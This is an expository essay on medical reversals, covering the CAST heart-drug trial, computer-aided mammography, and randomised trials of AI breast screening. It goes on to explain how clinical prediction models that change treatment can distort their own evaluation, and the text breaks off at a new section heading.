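The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows how a practice can seem to work for years while it kills people. A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system, and many survivors then have extra beats, in which a lower chamber contracts too early. When hospitals began monitoring heart rhythms continuously in the late 1960s, doctors saw these beats as warnings of a fatal rhythm and treated them. They did so for two decades without trial evidence that treatment helped, according to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*.

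Studies had linked between a quarter and a half of sudden cardiac deaths to disturbed rhythms, and several drugs clearly reduced the extra beats that were a warning sign. It was therefore plausible that these drugs would prevent such deaths.

*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) draws on a history by the philosopher Bennett Holman to describe how this became the accepted view. Even Bernard Lown, a cardiologist who promoted the link between extra heartbeats and sudden death, warned that only a minority of patients needed the drugs. The FDA, the American drug regulator, held a conference with the manufacturers to decide whether new drugs must be shown to prevent deaths or only to suppress extra beats. Suppression is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Joel Morganroth, who led the expert panel with support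 from drug companies, steered it towards suppression, and the FDA accepted this although some of its staff had doubts. The companies then paid for seminars and republished favourable studies. By the time doctors were prescribing the drugs widely, the experts seemed to agree far more than they did.

David Rind, a hospital trainee at the time, recalls in Sensible Medicine's *Most Important* that cardiologists tried one drug after another on a patient until they found one that suppressed the disturbance. Patients for whom they found such a drug lived much longer than the others, which seemed to confirm the theory. Rind asked his seniors how they knew that the first group would not have lived longer anyway. A heart that responds to a drug may simply be healthier, in which case the tests identified patients who were already likely to live longer, and doctors wrongly credited the drugs. Adding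 more patients of the same kind would not have removed this confounding.

CAST dealt with the problem by giving every patient a drug first. Patients went on to the main stage only if they tolerated a drug and it cut their extra beats by at least 80% and their short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary from the trial's sponsor, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to continue with the drug or take a placebo. Patients in both groups had therefore responded to a drug, and the only planned difference was whether they kept taking it.

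The cardiologist Eric Van De Graaff writes that prominent colleagues were "aghast" at the idea of a placebo arm, which meant withholding the drugs from people at risk of sudden death. If the drugs had worked as everyone hoped, the objectors would have been right that patients in that arm would die for lack of treatment.

On 11 April 1989, the trial's safety board looked at the results so far. To its surprise, as the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* recounts, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died after an average of ten months. In the placebo group, 22 of 725 had died. The investigators stopped giving both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports the final figures:

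| | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, but the investigators stopped that part early too because too many patients died in their first two weeks on it (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992).

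An individual doctor had almost no chance of noticing the harm. A cardiologist with 40 such patients would have lost about three of them in ten months on the drugs, and one or two without. All of them had survived a heart attack, so a sudden death seemed to be caused by their heart disease. Larger groups of patients did not reveal the harm either when everyone in them took the drug. Pratt and Moye note in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that the records of more than 3,000 patients treated earlier had shown no sign of it.

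Several things made the trial possible despite the objections. A public institute with no drug to sell paid for it. The institute had also run a pilot study, which began in 1982. According to a copy of the trial's registry record hosted by Veeva, the pilot was meant to test whether doctors could recruit such patients for a blinded trial, whether the drugs could safely suppress extra beats for a year, and whether patients would keep taking them. With 500 patients, the pilot was far too small to measure an effect on deaths, but it showed that a placebo group was practical. The patients in CAST had few or no symptoms from their extra beats, so those on placebo missed little symptom relief. And despite the apparent consensus, a fair number of experts had never been convinced.

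Even so, enrolment for the main trial started only in 1987. The James Lind Library, which documents the history of fair tests in medicine, attributes the delay partly to small trials that measured unimportant outcomes, to publication bias, and to fashion. Around 1980, cardiologists interested in heart attack survivors had turned their attention to beta blockers, another type of heart drug.

The theory behind the treatment was partly right, since disturbed heart rhythms do kill people after heart attacks. *Improved survival with an implanted defibrillator in patients with coronary disease* (1996) reports a trial of 196 high-risk heart attack survivors in which a device that shocks the heart out of a dangerous rhythm saved lives.

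### A practice that held up

Surgeons traditionally stop the heart for coronary bypass surgery and let a machine pump the blood. In the 1990s many returned to operating on the beating heart because they worried that clamping the main artery caused strokes and observational studies showed better early results with the beating-heart method. Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe two large trials that later compared the methods. In one, with 2,203 patients, those who had beating-heart surgery were 28% more likely to die within five years. In the other, with 4,752 patients, the rates of death and serious complications were nearly the same.

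Herrera-Perez and colleagues list both trials as reversals of the beating-heart method, but the trials also vindicated the older method. The comparison was easy to arrange because many surgeons still practised each method and both groups of patients received an operation.

### Does a high failure rate make every standard doubtful?

Some people think this record is reason enough to doubt any accepted practice that nobody has properly tested. John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies the reliability of science, told Susan Ipaktchian (2012) that many of the practices that failed had come into use long ago with little or no evidence. If practices usually become accepted this way, acceptance is weak evidence that they work. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga goes further. Scientific American's *Is Medicine Overrated?* reports his argument that people would be healthier if they used medical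 treatments much less often.

The usual reply is that a general rate says little about a practice with strong evidence of its own. Both sides have a point, and a calculation shows where each applies. Let $p$ be the share of comparable practices that fail. Suppose that a certain kind of study shows a benefit with probability $a$ if the practice works and with probability $b$ if it doesn't. After such a study has shown a benefit, the probability that the practice nevertheless fails is

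$$\frac{p\,b}{p\,b + (1-p)\,a}.$$

A loose before-and-after comparison might show a benefit 90% of the time for a practice that works and 60% of the time for one that doesn't. If the base rate of failure, $p$, is 40%, a practice that has passed only this test still has a 31% chance of being a failure, which is not much lower than the base rate. A large randomised trial might show a benefit 80% of the time for a practice that works and 2.5% of the time for one that doesn't. Passing that trial would lower the chance of failure to 2%. If the base rate is 20% instead, the chance of failure is 14% after the loose comparison and less than 1% after the trial. Reversal rates are therefore a good reason to doubt practices with weak evidence, but very little reason to doubt those supported by a good trial.

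Deciding what counts as strong evidence is harder. The heart drugs had passed good tests of whether they suppressed extra beats, but the best evidence on deaths, the outcome that mattered, was Rind's confounded comparison. An AI system can be in the same position if its trials measured how many cancers it found but not how long patients lived. Evidence also becomes less relevant when the software changes, as it has since the Swedish breast-screening trial. A first generation of mammography software lost acceptance after clinics had used it for years.

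The general rate is also a poor guide to AI. Drugs make up a third of the 396 reversals and procedures a fifth. Only 24 concern diagnostic instruments, screening tests or treatment algorithms, the categories closest to most medical AI. Herrera-Perez and colleagues sorted only the failures by type, so we can't tell how often practices of that sort pass. Anyone who applies the 40% figure to an AI triage tool assumes that such tools fail about as often as the drugs and operations that researchers happened to test.

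Even where the argument holds, it supports testing a practice rather than dropping it. *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* (Prasad and Ioannidis, 2014) distinguishes practices that good studies have contradicted from those that merely lack proof. An ethics committee could reasonably do the same. Medicine's record gives the committee some reason to allow a low-risk test of a standard that rests on weak evidence, even if every expert supports that standard. The committee would have much less reason to allow the test if a recent trial had measured the right outcome.

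### How long reversed practices last

A trial helps patients only if doctors then change what they do, and they often change slowly. The New York Times' *Why doctors offer treatments that may not help* (2019) says this takes years or even decades, partly because some doctors still rely on weak evidence for a practice after strong evidence has gone against it. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also describe the change as slow and say it meets resistance. Solid measurements are scarce. *eLife*'s reviewers asked how long practices tend to last before a trial overturns them, but their paper does not answer this. Bolder's *Identifying Medical Reversals* (2019) notes that economists and health researchers have studied how doctors take up new treatments much more than how they give up bad ones.

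The existing figures show how common low-value care is at one time, but not how long any one practice continues after a negative trial. One study that Herrera-Perez and colleagues cite looked at 26 services of little value among older Americans insured by Medicare, the public programme. At least a quarter of the people covered received one or more of these services in 2008–2009, at a cost of between $1.9 billion and $8.5 billion.

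Individual cases vary widely. In 2008, the FDA approved bevacizumab, a cancer drug that cost $88,000 a year per patient, for advanced breast cancer on early evidence. It withdrew that approval in November 2011 after further studies found that patients did not live longer. In the heart drug case, Van De Graaff writes that cardiologists no longer try to suppress extra beats that cause no symptoms after a heart attack, but hospitals have kept monitoring for them. In one hospital study, monitors sounded more than 850,000 alarms for extra beats in one month, a third of all their alarms.

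Doctors can also apply a reversal too broadly. CAST enrolled people who had recently had a heart attack, and the FDA's warning about flecainide concerns patients like them. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, doctors also avoided the drug in people with quite different heart conditions, such as thickened heart muscle, for whom there was no direct evidence of harm.

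## Mammography software: one standard overturned, a successor spreading

Researchers have counted few reversals that involve software, and their lists of randomised trials leave out one from breast screening. In the late 1990s, American radiologists began using computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The radiologist looks at the marks and decides whether the woman needs more tests. CAD came before deep learning, the technique today's AI tools use to learn to recognise cancer from very large numbers of images.

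### How CAD became routine

The FDA approved CAD for mammography in 1998. In 2001, radiologists used it to read fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare increased its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of the screening mammograms of women on Medicare. The timing suggests the higher payment encouraged adoption, although clinics were also replacing film with digital images in those years. Medicare paid about $7 per examination and many private insurers paid more than $20, for a total of over $400 million a year.

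The evidence in CAD's favour came largely from three kinds of study, each with a weak baseline. In laboratory studies, researchers ran the software on selected mammograms and found that it marked most of the cancers. It also marked a lot of healthy tissue, which matters much more in a clinic, where cancer is rare. CAD would put 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on the images of 1,000 women at an ordinary screening, about five of whom have cancer. Even if it marked all five cancers, the radiologist would have to dismiss 400 to 800 false marks for each cancer.

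Other researchers asked radiologists to record a reading without CAD, then look at CAD's marks and record a second reading. Any cancer that a radiologist added the second time was credited to CAD. But a radiologist who knows that the software is about to check the image may search it less carefully at first, which would lower the score without CAD and make the software look more useful than it was. The right baseline was a radiologist who would not have CAD's help at any stage.

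A third group of studies compared clinics before and after they bought CAD, with the usual problems of such comparisons.

None of these designs was good at detecting the harm CAD could do. In one large experiment, radiologists were less likely to call a visible growth abnormal if CAD had failed to mark it. They seem to have taken the missing mark as reassurance, so the software could cause them to overlook cancers they would otherwise have noticed.

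Some early results were unfavourable. In 2008, researchers who pooled ten studies found that CAD led to more women being called back for tests without significantly increasing the number of cancers found. Two comparisons in ordinary American clinics did not support CAD either. Its defenders could reply that many of the mammograms were on film and that the radiologists were still learning to use the software.

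One large European trial did randomise, but it compared one radiologist using CAD with two radiologists working without it. That comparison is useful in Britain, where two people read each mammogram, but it could not show whether CAD helped a radiologist who reads alone, as most American ones do.

### The radiologists who read both ways

In 2015, researchers using records from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a group of American mammography registries, published a much larger comparison. It covered 625,625 digital screening examinations of 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. The researchers linked the examinations to cancer registries to see which women were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year, or before their next screening if that came sooner.

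This let them calculate sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whose mammogram the radiologist flagged, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist cleared.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity among the 107 radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

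Chance could easily explain the two-point gap in overall sensitivity. The only clear difference in the cancers found was that radiologists using CAD found more ductal carcinoma in situ (1.2 against 0.9 per 1,000), an early growth confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. They did not find more invasive cancers. The results stayed the same when the researchers left out each radiologist's first year with CAD to allow for learning.

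Radiologists differ in skill, so the researchers looked separately at the 107 who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without. These radiologists found about five cancers for every one they missed when they used CAD, and between eight and nine when they didn't. After adjustment for differences between the women, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53).

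That figure is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.29 to 0.97, which barely excludes no difference. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At the study's overall cancer rate, those would include about 230 cancers, of which the radiologists missed perhaps two dozen. The researchers advised caution about this result. The study is strong evidence that CAD brought no large benefit, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

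The comparison was possible only because adoption had been uneven, which nobody had planned as an experiment. Of the 271 radiologists, 82 never used CAD, 82 always did, and 107 worked at some sites that had it and others that did not. If every clinic had bought CAD in 2003, the registries would have held just as many mammograms and cancers but no baseline. The opportunity was shrinking, since by 2012 radiologists were using CAD with digital images for 83% of the screening mammograms in the consortium's records. A later comparison would have been smaller, and probably less trustworthy because the last clinics without CAD would have been unusual in other ways too.

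### What might still have confounded the result

Women were not randomly assigned to have their mammograms read with CAD. About 80% of the examinations with CAD were of white women, compared with 49% of those without. Women in the CAD group had also been screened more recently, with 73% of their examinations coming about a year after the last one, compared with 58% in the other group. A tumour that has had longer to grow is easier to see, so the longer gaps between screenings in the group without CAD would make its radiologists look better than they were.

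The researchers adjusted for race, age, the time since the last mammogram, the year and the registry, but could not adjust for everything. Clinics may have used CAD more often for difficult images. Dense breast tissue can hide a tumour, and density was missing from the records of 40% of the examinations without CAD, compared with 14% of those with it. Among women of similar known density, the researchers found no difference in accuracy with and without CAD, but this comparison leaves out the examinations with missing density.

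Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill between people, but not differences between the places where they worked. A site without CAD might have had better equipment or patients whose mammograms were easier to read. But the radiologists did better without CAD even though they used it for most examinations (a median of 93%) and so might have been out of practice without it.

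### How separate payment ended

The researchers questioned whether insurers should keep paying extra for CAD. Separate payment ended soon afterwards, but through a change in billing. EmblemHealth (2016), a New York insurer, told its doctors that the CAD codes would disappear on 1 January 2017 and that new mammography codes would include CAD. According to AuntMinnie's *How will 2017 coding changes affect radiology?*, Medicare kept its own mammography codes for another year but stopped paying separately for CAD. Medicare moved to the new codes at the start of 2018, according to the insurer ConnectiCare.

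Clinics could still use CAD after this, but they no longer earned more by doing so. It had remained popular until then. UCLA Radiology's *UCLA leads $16 million PRISM trial testing the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that over 90% of American imaging centres used it by 2016, the year after the consortium's results came out. By that time radiologists had been using it widely for about a decade. A randomised trial in the first few years could have given a clearer answer sooner.

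### What the Swedish trial measured

The new generation of software has had such a trial, the Swedish MASAI study, which is the basis for Topol's argument that all mammograms should include AI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software sent some mammograms to one radiologist and some to two, and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. It was therefore meant to save work as well as find cancers. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) reports 44% less reading and 29% more cancers found in the AI group.

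Finding more cancers isn't always good for patients. Some grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and detecting them, which doctors call overdiagnosis, leads to unnecessary treatment. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years if no further round was due. Some had been visible on the mammogram and others grew afterwards. An effective screening programme should leave fewer of them.

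Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers against 93. The ratio of the two rates is

$$\frac{1.55}{1.76} = 0.88,$$

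or 12% fewer interval cancers with AI. This difference is not statistically distinguishable from none. If the AI had no effect, a gap at least this large would turn up in about 41% of such trials. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

MASAI nevertheless met its goal. It was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new practice is worse than the old one by no more than a set margin. The investigators set the margin at 20%, so the AI would count as non-inferior if the top of the confidence interval stayed below 1.20. It reached 1.18. This is a sensible test for a tool that saves so much work, but the margin is a judgement about how much harm would be acceptable, and this one allowed about 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women. If later versions only have to pass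 the same test against earlier ones, small losses could add up.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a larger difference than chance would easily explain. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the AI group did not have more false alarms. The higher sensitivity is encouraging, but it may overstate the benefit. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including harmless ones.

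The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. That is 76 more, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, or about 33 fewer at the favourable end of the confidence interval. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some of the women with these cancers will benefit from earlier treatment and others may have been overdiagnosed, but the trial can't yet show how many of each there are.

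Some results suggest that the AI helped with serious cancers. Its advantage in sensitivity held for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the ducts, the opposite of the pattern with CAD. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than two centimetres or had spread into the skin or chest wall (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as descriptions, and differences this small can arise by chance.

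### Two trials that still have a group without AI

MASAI is over, but two larger trials are still assigning women to screening without AI.

| Trial | Group without AI | Groups with AI | What chance decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Two radiologists | AI sorts mammograms for one or two radiologists and marks suspicious areas | Each woman's group | Complete |
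| EDITH, England | Two human readers | AI replaces the second reader, or AI sorts mammograms for one or two readers | Each clinic day's group | Recruiting, first site open |
| PRISM, United States | One radiologist | One radiologist with AI | Whether AI is on for each examination | Recruiting |

EDITH will run in the National Health Service (NHS). ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK* (2025), the trial's entry in a public registry, gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. Each centre handles all of a clinic day's mammograms in the same way. A third of the days go to ordinary screening and a third to each of the two AI methods. Women learn about the trial from their invitation letter and take part unless they opt out, which is much more practical in a trial of that size than asking each woman to sign a form.

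In one AI group, a human reads the mammogram first and the AI is the second reader. In the other, the AI reads first. Mammograms it rates as low-risk go to one human reader, and the rest go to two, who can see its rating. Cases it rates as very high-risk always go to arbitration, where another expert or a panel makes the final decision. At least one human reads every mammogram in all three groups.

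To count as a meaningful improvement, an AI method must find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than ordinary screening, and it should lead to no more than two additional recalls per 1,000. Sian Taylor-Phillips, who co-leads the trial, wants to avoid unnecessary recalls and overdiagnosis, according to *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. The investigators will count interval cancers over three years and cancers found at the next screening, which will help to interpret a result like MASAI's. If the AI is finding cancers earlier, the group screened without it should catch up at the next round, whereas a lasting surplus in the AI group would suggest overdiagnosis.

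EDITH's registry entry listed a planned start of May 2026. Recruitment began in Cambridge that November, and The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) confirmed on 4 December that the trial was under way. An ethics committee had approved it in November 2025, before MASAI's final results appeared. A comparison group without AI still seems justified. Women in it get the NHS's current standard of care, with two human readers, and experts can reasonably disagree about how many of the extra cancers detected in Sweden were worth finding.

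Staff shortages may threaten this baseline before ethical concerns do. Britain has too few radiologists, and the Royal College of Radiologists warns in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that the trial will not meet the immediate need for more. If the NHS comes to rely on the time AI saves, it may no longer have enough staff to give a control group two human readers.

PRISM covers six American health systems and aims for 400,000 examinations. Its investigators designed it with CAD in mind. UCLA Radiology quotes Hannah Milch, one of PRISM's leaders, on CAD's rapid adoption and disappointing results: "So this time, we want to do a better job". Another PRISM leader, the biostatistician Diana Miglioretti, worked on the consortium's study of CAD.

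The design corrects the main weakness of that study. UCSD's *A Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance* describes an automated system that switches the AI on or off at random within minutes of each mammogram. Radiologists learn whether the AI is on only when they open the images, and they can't turn it on for an examination assigned to go without it. Each radiologist therefore reads many mammograms with the AI and many without it, as the 107 did with CAD, but doesn't choose which ones get the AI. The investigators can also follow how each radiologist's results change with experience.

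PRISM randomises women again when they return in the second year, so many will have one mammogram read with AI and the next without. This is fine for counting cancers found, recalls and cancers diagnosed soon after each mammogram, but it makes the trial a poor way to learn whether years of screening with AI save lives.

PRISM also allows a larger increase in recalls than EDITH. Its investigators expect the recall rate with AI to be no more than 1.5 percentage points higher after a learning period, according to MedPath's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Breast Cancer Screening*. That is up to 15 more women per 1,000, compared with two in EDITH. American radiologists already recalled about 90 women per 1,000 in the consortium's study, so 15 more would be an increase of about a sixth.

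The trial began in October 2025. FindATrial's *Screening mammograms with or without AI assistance for breast cancer detection* showed all six health systems recruiting in mid-2026, and UCSD was still accepting patients in November. A copy of the trial's registry record at AI Analytics lists completion dates of March 2028 for the main outcomes and March 2030 for the whole study.

### Better evidence than CAD had

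CAD spread through American clinics before anyone had run a randomised trial of it as those clinics used it. Its successor already has a large randomised trial in ordinary screening, MASAI, whose main outcome includes cancers that radiologists miss. MASAI tested the radiologists and the software together, so if radiologists had relied too much on the AI, as they seem to have done with CAD, the resulting missed cancers would have worsened the AI group's results.

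Less rigorous evidence supports the same conclusion. *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease* summarises PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, in which radiologists using AI found 17.6% more cancers and recalled fewer women. PRAIM was not randomised, so on its own it would be open to the same doubts as the consortium's comparison, but it is more convincing alongside MASAI.

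The effect on survival is still unknown, and so is the effect in American clinics. Radiologists there usually read alone, and in PRISM they read mostly from three-dimensional images. A radiologist reading alone might gain more from AI than a pair would, or might defer to it more because no colleague is checking.

PRISM tests a single product, Transpara, so it will leave the same doubt about other products as MASAI did. EDITH includes four companies and randomly assigns one product to each centre, but that leaves only seven or eight centres per product. Its investigators will therefore also compare the products on stored mammograms near the end of the trial. This is a cheap way to rank them, but stored images can't show how a radiologist will respond to each product's advice, which is what the early tests of CAD got wrong.

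Both groups without AI are temporary. Enrolment in EDITH is due to end in November 2028, some months after PRISM is expected to finish measuring its main outcomes. One of EDITH's stated aims is to develop a way to monitor the software after a national rollout, when the NHS may no longer screen any women without it.

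## How a system in general use can hide its own errors

When every hospital in a health service uses the same AI system, the service no longer has a comparison group, though records of predictions and patient outcomes accumulate faster than in any trial. Doctors act on the predictions before the outcomes are known, so the system influences the outcomes used to check it. An analyst who overlooks this can conclude that a useful model has failed or that a harmful one works.

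### Predictions that change the outcome

Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 50% risk of a heart attack if nobody treats them. A model trained on old records correctly estimates their risk at 50%. The hospital has set it to flag anyone above 20%, so it flags all of them. Doctors give them a drug that cuts the risk to 10%, and 100 have heart attacks instead of 500.

A year later, the hospital retrains the model on its latest records. Only 100 of the 1,000 patients of this kind in those records had heart attacks, so the new version estimates the risk at 10% and flags nobody. Doctors stop giving the drug, and 500 of the next 1,000 patients have heart attacks. Another retraining brings the estimate back to 50%.

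| Year | Predicted risk | Do doctors treat? | Heart attacks per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Yes | 100 |
| 2 | 10% | No | 500 |
| 3 | 50% | Yes | 100 |
| 4 | 10% | No | 500 |

The hospital averages 300 heart attacks a year, compared with 100 if it had never retrained the first model. Each version also looks badly wrong in the year it is used, so retraining again seems justified.

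Naive updating means retraining a model on outcomes that its own earlier predictions have changed. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, compare it to flu vaccination. In an unvaccinated population, the risk of flu is high enough to justify vaccinating widely. Once people are vaccinated, the risk looks low, and someone using a new risk score might conclude that nobody needs the vaccine.

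*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) uses $f(x)$ for the risk of a patient with characteristics $x$ when no score is in use, and $g(x;\rho)$ for the risk when doctors use a score $\rho$. In the example, $f$ is 50%, while $g$ is 10% if the score is above the hospital's threshold and 50% if it is below. A doctor deciding whether to give the drug needs to know $f$, but records from a hospital that uses the score reflect $g$, and naive updating treats $g$ as $f$. If every patient gets a score, nobody can observe $f$.

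The hospital can't fix the problem by retraining only on patients who had a score but no treatment, because doctors chose whom to leave untreated. One remedy is a holdout, a random share of patients who get no score. Another is to adjust for treatment, but this is often hard. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) points out that records may not show whether a clinician used the model, and even when they do, they don't show how the clinician responded. Simply adding treatment to the model as another predictor can make the problem worse, because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so treatment can look like a risk factor.

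Naive updating can do considerable damage to a model. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation that used data from 130,000 intensive care admissions. A model for predicting deaths lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. Using one model can also make the data less reliable for building another. A new model for predicting deaths, built after a model for kidney injury had come into use, lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.

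A hospital that only monitors its model, without retraining it, might make a different mistake and abandon a model that is saving lives because it appears to perform badly. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated models that prompted doctors to prevent the predicted harm. The more harm the doctors prevented, the worse the model appeared to perform. When a model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, its measured sensitivity was off by about 40%, though its real ability to predict had not changed.

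Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many events the treatment prevented and adding them back. In the example, 100 observed heart attacks plus 400 prevented ones gives the original 500. Their simulations suggest the method works well, but it requires an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. The best source is usually a trial in which some patients went untreated.

### Why a stable model can still be a bad one

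Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict, which they call performative. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the cases and outcomes that arise once people act on a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell(Z;\theta)$ for the model's error on a case $Z$. The model's average error on the data that result from its own use is its performative risk,

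$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that result from its use:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

Retraining a stable model produces the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the error measure is mathematically well behaved and a small change in the model never has a large effect on outcomes. The hospital's threshold breaks the second condition, because a score that drops from 21% to 19% raises a patient's actual risk by 40 percentage points.

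Suppose the doctors instead match the dose to the score, with the full dose at a predicted risk of 50%, half at 25%, and so on. If the benefit is proportional to the dose, the patient's actual risk is

$$g(\rho) = 0.5 - 0.8\rho.$$

Successive versions of the model now predict risks of 50%, 10%, 42%, 16%, 37% and 20%, before settling at about 28%. At that point, the predictions match the outcomes and retraining changes nothing. An auditor would find the model almost perfectly accurate. But 278 of every 1,000 patients now have heart attacks, compared with 100 under the first version, whose predictions seemed wrong by 40 points. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the stable score is about 30%. Using less of the drug may be sensible if it is expensive or has bad side effects, but here the dose fell without anybody considering its price or side effects.

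Liley and colleagues show that whether scores settle depends on how strongly doctors respond to them. The scores will generally swing between two values forever if, near the settling point, each extra point of predicted risk leads doctors to remove at least one point of actual risk.

Some predictions make themselves come true. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to an applicant who seems likely to default, which makes default more likely. Suppose certain borrowers default 10% of the time at the ordinary rate and 20% at the high rate. If a model predicts 20%, the bank charges the high rate and 20% default. If a model predicts 10%, the bank charges the ordinary rate and 10% default. Both models are stable and accurate, but one doubles the number of defaults. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), the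 data that a stable model induces cannot refute it. The bank would have to try the other interest rate to see how it changes defaults.

Stability does not even guarantee a low prediction error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods that search for stable models find the one with the highest performative risk. Minimising performative risk directly is not a safe goal either, as Perdomo and colleagues' example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast shows. If a forecast of 50% heads makes the coin land heads 70% of the time, and each further percentage point of forecast adds 0.2 points, the stable forecast is 75%, which is exactly right. A forecast of 83% is wrong, since heads then come up only 77% of the time, but its average squared error is slightly lower because it makes the coin more predictable. In a hospital, minimising performative risk could similarly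 favour a model that makes deaths more predictable, when the aim is to reduce them.

### Harmful models that look accurate

A model can score better than before because it has harmed patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients whom radiotherapy would have helped.

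Hospitals commonly judge such models by their discrimination, which is how well they rank patients. The usual measure is the AUC. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, the results might be:

| | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | All survivors | AUC |
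|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model, all 200 treated | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 |
| With the model, only slow-growing tumours treated | 60 | 20 | 80 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die, and the AUC goes up because they are the people whom the model expected to do badly.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a treatment helps patients with good and poor outlooks alike, and a hospital that used to treat everyone starts to treat only those with a good outlook, the AUC cannot fall. In their simulations, it sometimes rose by more than 0.1 in harmful cases. Conversely, the AUC of a model that directs a useful drug to high-risk patients can fall because the model works. A rise or fall in the AUC therefore means little unless the analyst knows whom the hospital treated before and whether the model predicts a good outcome or a bad one. The proofs cover only a simple setting, in which the model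 uses one yes-or-no characteristic and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one.

Another common check is calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it has made no difference to outcomes. Either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only where treatment has no effect.

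A calibration check would have revealed a problem in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicted that 40 of the patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20 did. However, researchers assess calibration much less often than discrimination, and the standard response to poor calibration is to retrain the model. The retrained model would correctly predict 20 survivors, so it would be well calibrated, and it would have a better AUC than the original. The hospital's new records would not show that 40 of these patients used to survive.

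Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend that hospitals track treatment decisions and patient outcomes, not just accuracy. They consider the best test a trial that randomly assigns which caregivers get access to the model. They also note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI, as it stood in early 2024, concentrated on predictive performance, which would not catch a model like this one.

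### Life support after cardiac arrest

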